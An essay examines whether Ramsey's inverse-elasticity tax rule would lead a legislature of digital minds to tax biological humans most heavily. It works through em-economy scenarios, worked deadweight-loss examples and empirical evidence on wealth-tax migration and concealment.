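# Inverse-elasticity taxation and biological humans as an immobile tax base

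## The question and the ideas it rests on

The inverse-elasticity rule comes from public finance, the economics of how governments raise and spend money. It says that, under certain conditions, a government that needs a fixed revenue does the least damage by putting the highest taxes on the things whose quantity changes least in response. Economists derived the rule for goods that people buy. In a society where most of the population runs on computers, it seems to imply that the government should tax biological humans most heavily.

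That society would have two kinds of taxpayer. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computing hardware, so that someone can copy it, pause it or move it to another machine. It may be an emulated human brain or an AI system. A biological human has one body, which nobody can copy and which crosses borders slowly. Suppose humans also own much of the land, and much of the wealth that people built up before digital minds arrived. A legislature in search of cheap revenue might then turn to them first. The reasoning has three steps:

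1. Efficient taxes fall on things that do not respond to tax.
2. Biological humans and their land respond less than digital minds do.
3. Efficient legislators would therefore tax humans hardest.

All three ideas need testing. The first is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions. The second is a factual claim that groups a body, a field and a portfolio of shares, which need not respond to tax in the same way. The third moves from how things behave to how people are treated, and assumes that legislators want to raise money with little waste and have no conflicting aims.

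### Humans as retired owners

The most detailed picture of such a society is in *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016). Hanson assumed that engineers learn to scan individual human brains and run working models of them, which he calls ems, and used standard economics and social science to work out what would follow. Because ems are cheap to copy, the supply of workers grows until almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware an em runs on. Humans cannot live on such wages, and they stop earning wages. According to the book's *Introduction*, they live far from the em cities, and most are comfortably retired on their investments in the em economy. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but the total they own rises fast, since the economy might double every month or so.

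Hanson has also made two remarks relevant to what these retired humans would own. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he said that ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. That land might not account for most of the Earth's land value, since the sites in greatest demand would be in the cities. On shares, Hanson wrote in a 2016 exchange on the website Econlib that humans could for a while own most of the em world. His opponent there, the economist Bryan Caplan, described the same situation in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, with ems vastly outnumbering humans, who hold most of the wealth and have become "true rentiers", people who live on what they own.

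Hanson, however, expects em society to be less democratic than today's rich countries, and he does not describe a parliament elected by a digital majority. He thinks one vote per em would work badly because ems run at very different speeds, and that votes weighted by speed might work better. Either system would leave humans with little say. With ten billion humans and a trillion ems, humans would cast about 1% of the votes if each human and em had one. If votes were weighted by speed, and the typical em ran a thousand times as fast as a human, the human share would drop to about one vote in a hundred thousand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making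 of such minds. A society that did either might never have a legislature controlled by digital minds.

No such legislature exists, and there are only forecasts of whether the minds themselves will. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, and defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90%. The survey's estimates for their creation were 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. The tax argument doesn't require subjective experience, because a system could earn, own and vote without it. But the argument does require that these systems have the vote, which digital minds may lack even if they exist.

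Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, model something close to the reverse case, an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and a government acting for humans taxes it. The government gives no weight to the AI entity's welfare. In the simplest version, the best tax rate on its capital equals the rate at which humans discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. The government stops there only because a higher rate would slow the growth of the capital it wants to tax later. A digital legislature that gave humans no weight could reason about human property in the same way, so it matters whose losses count as well as who responds to tax.

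### The basic terms

A **tax base** is what a government taxes, such as land, wages, wealth or spending. In 1696, England began taxing householders on the number of windows in their homes, which made windows the tax base. Oates and Schwab's *The Window Tax* describes how people responded by boarding up windows and building houses with very few of them. The tax lasted until 1851 despite the damage to health.

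The **elasticity** of a tax base is the percentage by which it shrinks when the return left after tax falls by 1%. If a tax cuts what the owners of server halls keep by 10%, and they respond by running 20% fewer halls in the country, the elasticity is 2. If they run only 1% fewer, it is 0.1. The country's surface area has an elasticity of zero. A base is mobile if it can leave the jurisdiction or change form to escape the tax, and immobile if it can do neither.

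The figure also depends on how long people have had to respond. *The Economic Approach to Tax Design*, a standard text from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, explains that higher petrol taxes cut petrol use more in the long run than in the short run, because drivers come to want more efficient cars and manufacturers supply them. This matters for the second step of the argument because a digital mind might move to another country's servers in an afternoon, while a human family might take ten years to sell up, emigrate or change how much it saves. A comparison made one year after a tax rise would make humans look less responsive than they are.

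**Deadweight loss** is the amount by which taxpayers' losses exceed the revenue the government collects, and it arises when people change their behaviour because of a tax. Suppose a window tax is five shillings a year. One householder values a spare window at eight shillings, so he keeps it, and the Treasury gains the five shillings he pays. His neighbour values hers at three shillings, so she boards it up. She loses three shillings' worth of daylight and the Treasury gains nothing from her, so the deadweight loss is three shillings. Landowners can't avoid a tax on land value in this way. Oates and Schwab (2014) point out that a tax on buildings can deter an owner from finishing a basement or adding a bathroom, while a tax on the value of the land alone gives no reason to change anything.

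The householder who kept his window is still five shillings poorer, but deadweight loss does not count this because the Treasury gains the same amount. A tax can therefore be perfectly efficient in this sense and still ruin the people who pay it. This is why the argument sounds more alarming when those people are a small minority with no wages.

**Incidence** is the question of who ends up poorer because of a tax, whoever the law says must pay it. Suppose the number of houses is fixed and a buyer will pay at most £300,000 in total for one. If the government charges buyers a duty of £10,000, the price falls to £290,000 and the seller bears the whole tax. The IFS says that every tax on a business is ultimately borne by its customers, employees or shareholders, and in Hanson's society many of the shareholders are human.

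**Economic rent** is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Suppose a plot beside a power station lets for £1,000 a month as a site for servers, while a farmer would pay £200. The extra £800 is rent. A tax of £500 a month on the server lease leaves the owner with £500, which is still more than the farmer would pay, so the servers stay. For a country's unimproved land taken as a whole, the entire return is rent, because the land would be there even if nobody paid for it. The return on buildings and machines is not all rent. Korinek and Lockwood separate rent from the normal return to capital, which is the return investors require before they will make a particular investment. A tax on rent causes no loss of efficiency, while a tax on the normal return discourages saving and building. A retired human's shares may yield some of each, and a dividend slip does not show the proportions.

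A **lump-sum tax** is one whose amount does not depend on anything the payer can change. Britain's community charge, or poll tax, came close to this, and the IFS cites the public's reaction to it to illustrate how unpopular such taxes are. The amount need not be equal for everyone. In principle a government can tie it to a fixed trait such as age, and being biological looks like another such trait. But it would stop being fixed if humans could have themselves emulated, and a tax on being biological would then be a tax on choosing not to do so. In *Em Redistribution*, a blog post written as he finished the book, Hanson suggested that aid systems might encourage or even require recipients to become ems, because ems cost less to support.

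Economists disagree about how useful rents and lump sums are in practice. IFS thinks neither is much of a guide for most policy, since most real taxes change behaviour. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes on rent can raise only limited revenue today, and that governments find pure rents hard to identify and politically hard to tax. They expect both land taxes and older reasoning about elasticities to matter more as wages shrink as a share of the economy. In Hanson's scenario, human wages shrink in this way, but the wages of ems take a growing share of world income.

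### Taxing land and taxing humans

The conclusion that legislators would "tax humans hardest" can mean two different policies. Legislators could tax land at the same rate whoever owns it, or they could tax humans at a higher rate because they are human.

A tax on ground rent can fall mainly on humans without mentioning them. If a government takes 30% of all ground rent and humans own 80% of the land by value, humans pay 80% of the revenue. The case for the tax rests on the fixed quantity of land. If every human sold their land to digital minds, the government would collect the same amount and the case for the tax would be just as strong.

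Mainstream tax theory does not rule out a higher rate for humans, but such a rate needs evidence about humans. The IFS accepts that a government might want to tax groups differently if some respond to high tax rates more than others, and that a single rate for everyone has an economic cost. It also wants a high standard of proof before a government departs from uniform treatment, because the responses are hard to measure and a more complicated system costs more to run. Horizontal equity, which requires a tax system to treat similar people in similar ways, is a further consideration against a higher rate. Much then depends on whether a human and a digital mind with the same property count as similar, which cannot be settled by measuring elasticities.

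Combining the two policies can also remove the property that made land attractive to tax. If human owners pay a surcharge of another 30% on top of the land tax above, a plot that yields £100 a year in ground rent leaves a human owner with £40 and a digital owner with £70. A digital buyer can then outbid any human who wants the plot only for its income. As humans sell, the surcharge raises less each year, because its base is human-held land rather than all land. To prevent this, the legislature would have to block sales or charge humans for land they used to own, and the tax would then no longer be a tax on land in any ordinary sense.

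A poll tax on humans avoids the problem of sales. But people who earn no wages can pay it only out of their land, shares and savings, or out of what someone gives them. People who own little would soon be unable to pay an amount that the wealthy would hardly notice. To raise a lot of money from humans, a legislature would have to go back to taxing what they own.

The two policies can be hard to tell apart in practice. A legislature might tax all land but exempt the sites that hold servers, which would leave humans paying most of the tax under a law that doesn't mention them. One test is whether the legislators would keep the exemption if humans owned the server sites and digital minds owned the rest.

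Humans might also pay more because they are richer, whatever their elasticity, much as governments today tax the rich to help the poor. Hanson writes that typical ems are poorer in purely financial terms than the poorest humans, so if humans simply joined the em world's system of redistribution, he would expect money to flow from humans to ems overall. A digital legislature could tax humans more for this reason even if they were the more responsive taxpayers, provided it thought helping poor ems was worth the extra deadweight loss.

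## How the inverse-elasticity rule works

### Ramsey's problem

The rule goes back to a 1927 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. Joseph Stiglitz's *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (2015) calls the paper a landmark in the economics of public finance. The economist A. C. Pigou had given Ramsey the problem of how a government should raise a fixed revenue by taxing the things people spend their income on, while harming people as little as possible. The government may set a different rate for each thing. Ramsey rejected as "entirely erroneous" the seemingly natural answer of taxing everything at the same rate.

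He simplified the problem heavily and listed what he had left out. He ignored distribution, including the fact that a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. He assumed that markets were competitive, that there was no foreign trade, and that the state had already corrected for costs that fall on bystanders, such as pollution.

Ramsey's general result is that the best taxes cut the production of every taxed good in the same proportion. If they cut wine production by 2%, they should also cut bread production by 2%. This requires different tax rates, because people keep buying bread when its price rises, and only a steep tax will make them buy 2% less. Ramsey proved the result for very small revenues. If supply and demand curves are straight lines, it holds for any revenue the government could raise. The rule is more complicated for goods that people use together. A tax on sugar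 might reduce the consumption of damsons, a sour plum, by a larger percentage than it reduces the consumption of sugar. The government would then have to subsidise damsons to keep the two cuts equal.

The inverse-elasticity rule is the special case in which goods do not affect one another. For each good,

t/p = k × (1/elasticity of demand + 1/elasticity of supply)

where t/p is the tax as a fraction of the price and k is the same number for every good. The government raises k until the taxes bring in enough. A good on which buyers or sellers respond little has a small elasticity, so its reciprocal is large and so is its tax. It does not matter which side fails to respond. If either side is completely rigid, the quantity stays put and the tax causes no loss, so Ramsey concluded that the whole revenue should come from that good.

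He added that if several goods are completely inelastic, the government can divide the revenue among them in any proportions. The rule therefore gives no reason to tax a human's field more than a digital mind's field.

Ramsey's treatment of goods from different places is closer to a special rate for humans. He allowed the same good from two places, such as corn from Norfolk and corn from Suffolk, to count as two goods. Where resources cannot move between the places, he advised taxing the less elastic source more heavily. A legislature could treat human and digital property as two such sources if property could not pass from one to the other.

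### Two bases and a revenue of 20

The rule is easiest to derive from the size of the deadweight loss. Take a base of size B with elasticity e, and tax it at rate t. The base shrinks by e × t × B. Some of the units that owners give up were barely worth keeping even without the tax, so losing them costs almost nothing. Others were almost worth keeping despite the tax, so losing them costs nearly the full amount of the tax. On average, each abandoned unit costs its owner half the tax. The loss is therefore

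½ × e × t² × B

Auerbach (1982), in *The Theory of Excess Burden and Optimal Taxation*, traced this formula to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who in 1844 calculated the loss as half the tax times the change in consumption. Because the tax rate is squared in the formula, doubling a tax quadruples the loss. Auerbach concluded that several small taxes usually do less harm than a few large ones, with somewhat higher rates where people respond less.

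Suppose the government taxes two bases and slightly raises the rate on one of them. For each extra unit of revenue, the loss grows by e × t. If e × t is higher on one base, the government can reduce the total loss by shifting some of the tax from that base to the other. The total loss is lowest when e × t is the same on both. Each rate then equals a common number k divided by that base's elasticity, and the size of the base does not appear in the formula.

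In a simplified example, a government needs to raise 20 from a human base and a digital base, each worth 100, with elasticities of 0.2 and 1.8 respectively. If we ignore the revenue lost as the bases shrink, k must be 0.036, which gives a rate of 18% on the human base and 2% on the digital base. Each base then shrinks by 3.6%, as Ramsey's general result requires.

| Policy | Rate on human base | Rate on digital base | Deadweight loss |
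|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-elasticity rule | 18% | 2% | 0.36 |
| Equal rates | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Tax humans only | 20% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Tax digital minds only | 0% | 20% | 3.60 |

Compared with equal rates, the rule reduces total deadweight loss by 0.64 units and moves 8 units of tax onto humans. Including deadweight loss, humans end up about 8.2 units worse off and digital minds about 8.9 units better off. The net gain is small relative to either amount, so legislators who valued a unit held by humans at even 1.1 times one held by digital minds would prefer equal rates.

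Humans may also own much less than half of the total. If the elasticities and revenue stay the same but the human base is 10 and the digital base is 190, the human rate must still be nine times the digital rate, and the two become about 64% and 7%. Humans then pay nearly a third of the tax while owning a twentieth of the property. A shrinking human share of wealth, which Hanson expects, would therefore raise the human rate if the government's needs grew as fast as the whole economy.

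However, a rate of 64% may be too high for the formula to be accurate. Ramsey claimed only that his simple results are approximately true for small taxes, and he noted that the limit depends on the curvature of supply and demand. He thought even a 500% tax on whisky might count as small. Nobody has data on that curvature for human property in an economy run by digital minds.

Rates based on mistaken elasticities can still cause a smaller loss than equal rates if the error is not too large. In the example with two bases of 100, a government that believes the human elasticity is 0.2 taxes humans at 18% and the other base at 2%. If the true human elasticity is 0.6, the loss is about 1.01, compared with 1.20 under equal rates. The unequal rates become worse only if the true figure is above about 0.77. A government could make an error that large if it measured human responses soon after a tax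 rise, before people had time to emigrate or change their saving.

### When property can change hands

The derivation also assumed that a tax on one base does not affect the other. Micheletto, Moore and colleagues (2025) state in *An Inverse-Ramsey Tax Rule* that the inverse-elasticity rule follows from Ramsey's general result if all cross-elasticities are zero, meaning that the price of one good has no effect on demand for another. Without that condition, the general result about equal proportional cuts still holds, but the government can no longer calculate each rate from a single elasticity.

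Human and digital property would probably fail this test, because one can become the other by sale. The example changes if each percentage point by which the human rate exceeds the digital rate moves 2 units of property from human to digital owners, on top of the responses already counted. Each sale made only to escape tax puts property with an owner who values it less, which adds to the loss. The best rates are then about 11.6% on humans and 8.4% on digital minds. A legislature that kept to 18% and 2% would lose 2.92, almost three times the loss from equal rates.

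The easier it is to switch, the closer the best rates are, and they are equal if switching costs nothing. The surcharge on human-held land in the previous section is an example, because humans can sell land far more easily than the total amount of land can shrink. For an asset that either group can own, the elasticity that matters to a special human rate includes how readily the asset changes hands, which can be high even when the asset's overall elasticity is low.

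Auerbach described how such effects work when a government already has other taxes in force. A new tax on one good pushes people towards its substitutes, and if those are already taxed, the government collects more revenue from them. The new tax can then reduce the total deadweight loss of the tax system. The reverse happens with goods that people use together, because the new tax reduces revenue from the existing tax on the other good. A legislature that set the human and digital rates separately, each from its own elasticity, would miss both effects.

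### Identical people and the missing lump-sum tax

Ramsey could ignore distribution because his economy effectively has one kind of person. The same household buys both bread and wine, so raising the tax on bread and lowering the tax on wine transfers nothing between households. In the two-base example, different groups own the bases, and 8 units of tax shift from one group to the other. The formula for the loss is unchanged, but it doesn't measure this transfer.

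Stiglitz pointed out that if everyone were identical, a government would not need Ramsey's taxes, because it could charge each person the same lump sum and cause no deadweight loss. Governments tax goods and incomes instead because people differ and an equal charge would fall hardest on the poor. A government that rejects a lump-sum tax for this reason also has to consider how its taxes on goods affect the poor. Stiglitz found something "distinctly unpleasant" in Ramsey's recommendations because the poor respond little to the price of necessities, so the rule puts high taxes on what they most need.

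The same difficulty faces legislators who want to tax humans hardest for the sake of efficiency. In the example, a flat charge on every human that raised 20 in total would cause no deadweight loss if nobody could avoid it, compared with 0.36 under the inverse-elasticity rule. Legislators who cared only about deadweight loss would choose the flat charge. If they rejected it because poorer humans could not pay, they would be giving weight to distribution, and they would have to do the same when choosing between 18% and 10%.

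A head tax on digital minds, unlike one on biological humans, would quickly affect how many there are, because someone decides whether to make each copy and would take the tax into account. A head tax causes little deadweight loss only if the size of the taxed group responds slowly to it. This supports the idea that biological humans are unusually efficient to tax, though with a head tax rather than high rates on their property.

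When economists add distribution to Ramsey's problem, low elasticities favour taxing necessities, while concern for equity favours taxing what the rich buy. The balance depends on how quickly the social value of a unit of money falls as the person receiving it gets richer. According to Stiglitz, specialists in optimal taxation broadly agree that it falls by 1 to 2% when income rises by 1%. At the lower figure, a unit of money would have about 1.11 times as much social value if it went to humans who were a tenth poorer than digital minds. In this example, that is enough to make equal rates better than 18% and 2%, despite the ninefold difference in elasticity. If humans were the richer group, as Hanson expects, the same calculation would favour taxing them more.

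### Production efficiency and the taxation of rents

Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), put Ramsey's problem into a model of a whole economy, with many different households, private firms and public production. The government can tax anything that households buy or sell, but it cannot set a separate lump sum for each person, so it cannot reach the best outcome imaginable. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that it should still keep production efficient, meaning that the economy could not make more of one thing without making less of another.

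The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the government had chosen the best possible taxes, but the economy was still producing less than it could. The government could then pay every household a slightly larger flat sum. Households would be better off, and the economy would have enough slack to supply the extra goods they bought. The original taxes were therefore not the best possible.

The government should therefore not tax goods that firms sell to one another. Firms pass such a tax on to consumers through prices, so the government could raise the same money by taxing consumers directly, without distorting how firms produce. For the same reason, a land tax that exempted server sites would be wasteful, because it would make land cheaper for servers than for other uses and draw them onto plots that a farm or factory could use better.

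Under this principle, digital minds might avoid much tax for reasons unrelated to mobility. If a firm rents the hardware that its digital workers run on, the hardware is an input, like fuel, and should not be taxed. If the workers rent it out of their own wages, it is closer to food, and the government may tax it. Hardware takes a large part of an em's income in Hanson's scenario, so the form of the employment contract could determine whether the largest item in digital minds' spending is taxable.

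The model allows different taxes for different groups. Diamond and Mirrlees expected the best taxes to vary between regions of a country if people did not migrate or shop across the boundary, and they thought it might well be desirable to tax different consumers differently. They also noted that if higher prices drive net taxpayers abroad, the best taxes change to reflect the lost revenue. This is the standard reason for caution in taxing digital minds who can leave, and it applies equally to humans who can leave.

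Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that private firms have constant returns to scale and so earn no pure profits, an assumption they described as critical. In such an economy there are no rents, supply is infinitely elastic, and the supply term in Ramsey's formula is zero, so only demand matters. This does not apply to land, because its owners earn rent.

Partha Dasgupta and Stiglitz dealt with this case in 1971. As Stiglitz recounts, they concluded that a government should tax rents before it turns to any tax that distorts behaviour. If it taxes rents at a rate s, the formula for goods that do not affect one another becomes

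t/p = k × (1/elasticity of demand + (1 − s)/elasticity of supply)

For a crop with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, the bracket equals 3 with no tax on rents, 2 with a 50% tax and 1 with a 100% tax. For any given k, the best tax on the crop is therefore two-thirds lower when rents are fully taxed than when they are untaxed. The best tax falls because taxing the crop lowers the rent of the fields that grow it, and a government that already takes half of that rent loses revenue equal to half of the reduction.

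When a legislature considers how to tax human-owned property, it matters whether the government already collects ground rent. If it does, the fixed supply of land is a much weaker reason to add a tax on what the land produces, and it is no reason at all if the government already taxes the full rent.

One reason governments do not tax away all profits, according to Stiglitz, is that part of what looks like pure profit is a reward for entrepreneurial effort, and they cannot tell which part. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that a government that cannot tax a rent directly may do better to tax something connected with it, even if this makes production less efficient. Their example was a higher tax on petrol when the government cannot tax the oil industry's profits. A digital legislature might similarly justify taxing the whole return on human shareholdings by saying that it could not separate the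 rent from the rest. The tax would reduce investment somewhat, and the argument would apply equally to shares that digital minds owned.

### Why rich countries set the rule aside

Ramsey assumed that a government could use only proportional taxes on goods. Modern governments can also tax income, at rates that rise with income. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Stiglitz showed that such an income tax can remove the case for taxing different goods at different rates.

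Suppose a government wants to take more from people with high earning power. It could put a heavy tax on yachts, but this would discourage people from earning the money for a yacht and push those who have the money towards purchases they like less. An income tax can collect the same amount from the same people, and it discourages earning without distorting what they buy. The yacht tax is useful only if buying yachts reveals something about earning power that income does not. The tax policy website Austaxpolicy gives the theorem's two conditions: goods must not be complements to leisure, and people's tastes must not depend on their ability to earn. If both hold, every good should carry the same tax.

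Few economists think the conditions hold exactly. Stiglitz noted that if more productive people, and only they, preferred chocolate ice cream to vanilla, a tax on chocolate ice cream could usefully supplement the income tax. But most economists expect little gain from such refinements, and administering many different tax rates is expensive. Stiglitz concluded that Ramsey's results have limited direct use in advanced countries and matter most in developing countries, where income taxes play a smaller part.

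The theorem's case against taxing goods at different rates is weaker for retired humans than for yacht buyers. In the standard version, people differ in how much they can earn, which an income tax can reach. Retired humans earn no wages, and they differ from digital minds and from one another in what they own. Cremer, Pestieau and Rochet (2001), in *Direct versus indirect taxation*, studied people who differ in both productivity and endowments, neither of which the government can observe. They proved that taxing goods at different rates then remains useful, even if people's choices among goods do not depend on how much they work. A legislature that could not see human wealth might therefore tax the goods that wealthy humans buy. It would have less need to do so if it had good land and share registers, because it could tax the property itself.

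Voters have shown little enthusiasm for Ramsey's reasoning either. Micheletto and colleagues cite surveys by Stefanie Stantcheva in which efficiency arguments played no role in Americans' views on income and estate taxes, and they propose overconfidence as an explanation. In their model all voters are identical, but each believes that he can avoid a taxed good more easily than others can. He therefore expects others to pay most of a tax on an elastic good, and underestimates how much their avoidance will reduce revenue. If the belief is strong enough, voters choose higher taxes on the more elastic good, the reverse of Ramsey's rule. The same bias could explain why people dislike estate taxes, retroactive taxes and lump-sum taxes, which they can do little or nothing to avoid.

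A digital majority might not share this reluctance when taxing humans. The voters in the model pay the taxes they choose, so they have to persuade themselves that the burden will fall on someone else. Digital voters wouldn't need to do this for a tax on human-held wealth, because humans would pay it. The historical unpopularity of taxes on immobile things is therefore weak evidence about how digital voters would act, since it comes mostly from electorates in which the owners of those things, or people who hoped to become owners, could vote.

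### Why Ramsey's reasoning might return

Korinek and Lockwood expect the rule to regain some of its importance if AI takes over most work. Today, they argue, the main harm from high taxes is that people work less. Taxes on spending and taxes on wages both have this effect, because both reduce what an hour's work will buy. Governments keep the overall level of tax down for fear of discouraging work. At moderate rates, pushing people towards one purchase rather than another does little harm, so governments can reasonably tax most goods alike.

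As labour income shrinks, this limit weakens and governments also lose their main source of revenue. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

labour's share ÷ (1 + responsiveness of work × labour's share)

With a responsiveness of 0.5, wage taxes could raise at most 46% of output when labour receives 60% of it, and less than 10% when labour receives 10%. The government would then turn to consumption taxes, at higher rates. Replacing all present American taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, according to a rough calculation. Since losses grow with the square of the rate, the loss from distorting the choice between goods would be about fourteen times as large at that rate as at 10%.

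At such rates, it becomes worthwhile to tax some goods more heavily than others. Some goods escape tax, some are easy to hide from the authorities, and some replace work that people can do themselves. A uniform tax makes dishwashers more expensive but leaves the time spent washing up by hand untaxed, so more people wash by hand. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher taxes on goods used in time-consuming activities and on goods that people consume alongside things the government cannot tax.

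This revival of Ramsey would not by itself lead to a higher rate on humans, because the higher rates would apply to particular goods, whoever bought them. The advice about untaxable goods could even lead to higher taxes on digital minds. If they kept much of their spending from being taxed, a government following that advice would look for taxable things they use alongside the untaxed goods, such as electricity, before concluding that only humans could pay.

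The gains might also be small. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, was not entirely convinced that the benefits of such refined taxes would outweigh their costs. If AI makes society very rich, he argued, fairly low consumption taxes could fund the government, and small distortions between goods would deserve little attention. The arithmetic of the two-base example supports him. If the government needs 10 instead of 20, the saving from the inverse-elasticity rule falls by three quarters, from 0.64 to 0.16, while the tax shifted onto humans falls only by half, from 8 to 4. A rich society with modest revenue needs would therefore have to shift more tax onto humans for each unit of waste it avoided.

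Korinek and Lockwood's prediction also depends on labour income fading for everyone, but in Hanson's scenario ems still earn wages. A tax on those wages could discourage work or drive it abroad, which would limit taxation as before, except that the workers would be ems.

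## What is really inelastic: bodies, land, savings and digital minds

The example with two bases used elasticities of 0.2 for humans and 1.8 for digital minds, chosen only to show how the rule works. We have evidence about real elasticities only for humans. It comes from places that changed their taxes on wealthy people, and the elasticity depends on whether the tax is based on where people live, on their land or on their shares. For digital minds, we can only reason from how computers work and what they cost.

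### Where people live

A human can escape a tax on residents by emigrating, which usually takes months or years and means leaving behind a home, friends and sometimes a language. Economists call the elasticity of the number of residents a mobility elasticity. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) reviewed estimates for highly paid people who cross national borders. The elasticity is between 1 and 1.6 for foreigners, such as footballers and inventors working abroad, and between 0.02 and 0.15 for a country's own citizens. The gap is partly arithmetic, because a few hundred arrivals are a large percentage of a small foreign population, while a few hundred departures are a tiny percentage of a native one.

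If moving is the only response, and the government gives no weight to the payers' welfare, the rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + elasticity). That is 38% for an elasticity of 1.6 and 98% for an elasticity of 0.02. The lower elasticity comes from people with jobs, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that humans in general can be taxed with little economic loss. Vital City, a New York policy journal, argues that most millionaires stay put because they can't take their careers, businesses and contacts with them. Retired humans would have fewer such ties, but they might still stay, since Kleven and colleagues also cite a Swiss study in which differences in inheritance tax had little effect on where retirees lived.

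Wealth taxes give closer evidence, because retired humans would live on what they own. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025), in *Taxing Top Wealth*, compared Swedes who were exposed to the wealth tax with Swedes who were not, before and after Sweden abolished it in 2007. Abolition reduced the emigration rate of wealthy people by 30%, but few left in any year, so the effect on the number of wealthy people living in Sweden was small. Raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run, and two earlier Danish reforms produced similar responses.

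Norway's 2022 tax rise had a sharper effect. The top rate on wealth went from 0.85% to 1.1%, and the tax on dividends also rose. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) found that the share of households with over 100 million kroner that emigrated in a year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%. Households with 15 to 25 million kroner, whose average wealth tax barely changed, showed no significant response. About 98% of the richest households stayed that year, but if 2% left every year and none came back, 45% would be gone after thirty years. Blandhol's data end in 2022, so they don't show whether the higher emigration rate lasted.

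A British reform cut after-tax income by 18% for wealthy people who had come as temporary residents. According to the labour economics institute IZA, it raised the share leaving by about 4.6 percentage points from a base of 4%. Departures more than doubled, yet the elasticity was only 0.26.

Comparing people who face a tax rise with similar people who don't is a more reliable way to measure tax-driven migration than counting departing millionaires. Time reports that scholars who made such a comparison in New Jersey found little migration after the state raised its top tax rates. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that had attacked a much-quoted count of 142,000 migrating millionaires, says in its press release *Study behind millionaire exodus claims drops author and numbers* that the report behind the count has since dropped its estimates.

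People can also move before a tax exists. In November 2026 Californians rejected a one-off tax of 5% on billionaires' net worth. It would have applied to those living in the state on 1 January, ten months before the vote (Newsweek, *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide*, 2026). Leaving after that date would not have avoided the tax, but some billionaires left before it. Croucher (2026), in *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*, reports an estimate by the economists Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros that nearly 30% of the tax base went with them. Fortune (2026) mentions only six prominent billionaires who had publicly announced their departure. Both figures can be right, because four men held about 40% of the state's billionaire wealth and two of them had begun moving out. A few departures can therefore substantially reduce the revenue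 from such a tax.

Economists disagreed about how taxpayers would respond, even though only around 200 people in a single state would pay the tax. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, expected it to raise about $100 billion with fairly minor losses of income tax. Rauh and Jaros expected it to raise about $30 billion and to reduce income tax revenue enough to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off overall.

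A digital legislature might give humans much less warning. If its members thought a thousand times as fast as humans, they could draft and pass a tax before most human owners had read about it.

The size of the jurisdiction also matters. Kleven and colleagues point out that the mobility elasticity falls towards zero as a jurisdiction grows to cover the whole world, since there is nowhere left to go. Under a world government, humans could not escape a tax by moving, and nor could digital minds if every server were on Earth. The difference in mobility between humans and digital minds is therefore greatest in a medium-sized country, where emigrating is hard for a family and there are plenty of servers across the border.

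### Land and buildings

An owner who emigrates leaves the land behind, and the government can keep taxing it. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) describes how Swiss cantons tax most wealth where the owner lives, but real estate where it is located. The owner can dispute the land's assessed value or sell it in a few weeks or months, but may still bear the tax through a lower sale price.

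Buildings respond slowly to a tax. Nearly every house standing today will be standing next year whatever the tax, so in the first year housing looks almost as fixed as land. Over fifty years owners can put off repairs and leave new houses unbuilt, though they would then live somewhere colder or more cramped. Some owners may instead save more. Brülhart and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which people saved slightly more when the authorities raised the taxable value of their homes, perhaps to make up for what the tax would take.

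Noonan, Kelly and Chase (2026) list real estate that billionaires held directly among the few assets the Californian measure would have exempted. This conflicts with the inverse-elasticity rule, because the state would have taxed movable shares while exempting the one asset that could not leave.

### Immobile owners and mobile savings

A person who can't leave Earth can still own shares in a company whose servers are on another continent. In comparing ways to spread the ownership of capital, Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that the shareholder still receives dividends if the company moves the servers. A local tax on the servers can cause the company to move them, even if the shareholder can't move. Moving the servers doesn't avoid a tax on the shareholder's worldwide wealth, but that tax works only if the government knows who owns the shares.

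Such knowledge is incomplete today. Kleven and colleagues expect capital to be more mobile than people, because it is less affected by attachment to particular places. They cite research that matched leaked offshore records with Scandinavian tax files and estimated that the richest 0.01% evade about a quarter of their tax by moving assets and investment income abroad, without having to move themselves.

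The Swiss evidence shows how much reporting matters. Swiss taxpayers declare their own financial assets, and banks do not report them to the tax authorities. Brülhart and colleagues found that when a canton cut its top wealth tax rate by one percentage point, declared wealth rose by at least 43% after six years. Studies of reforms in the Netherlands, Denmark and Catalonia had found 14% to 32%. One percentage point of wealth tax takes 23% of the return on an investment that earns 4.4% a year.

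Brülhart and colleagues compared Lucerne, which halved its wealth tax in 2009, with Bern, which cut its own by about 14%. Declared wealth in Lucerne rose by the equivalent of 187% for each percentage point of tax cut. Taxpayers moving to the canton accounted for 24% of the increase, and rising house prices for 21%. Extra saving, including money people kept because of the lower tax, explained at most 6%. The remaining 49% came from financial assets declared by people who had not moved. Earnings did not change. Brülhart and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people hid fewer assets after the tax cut.

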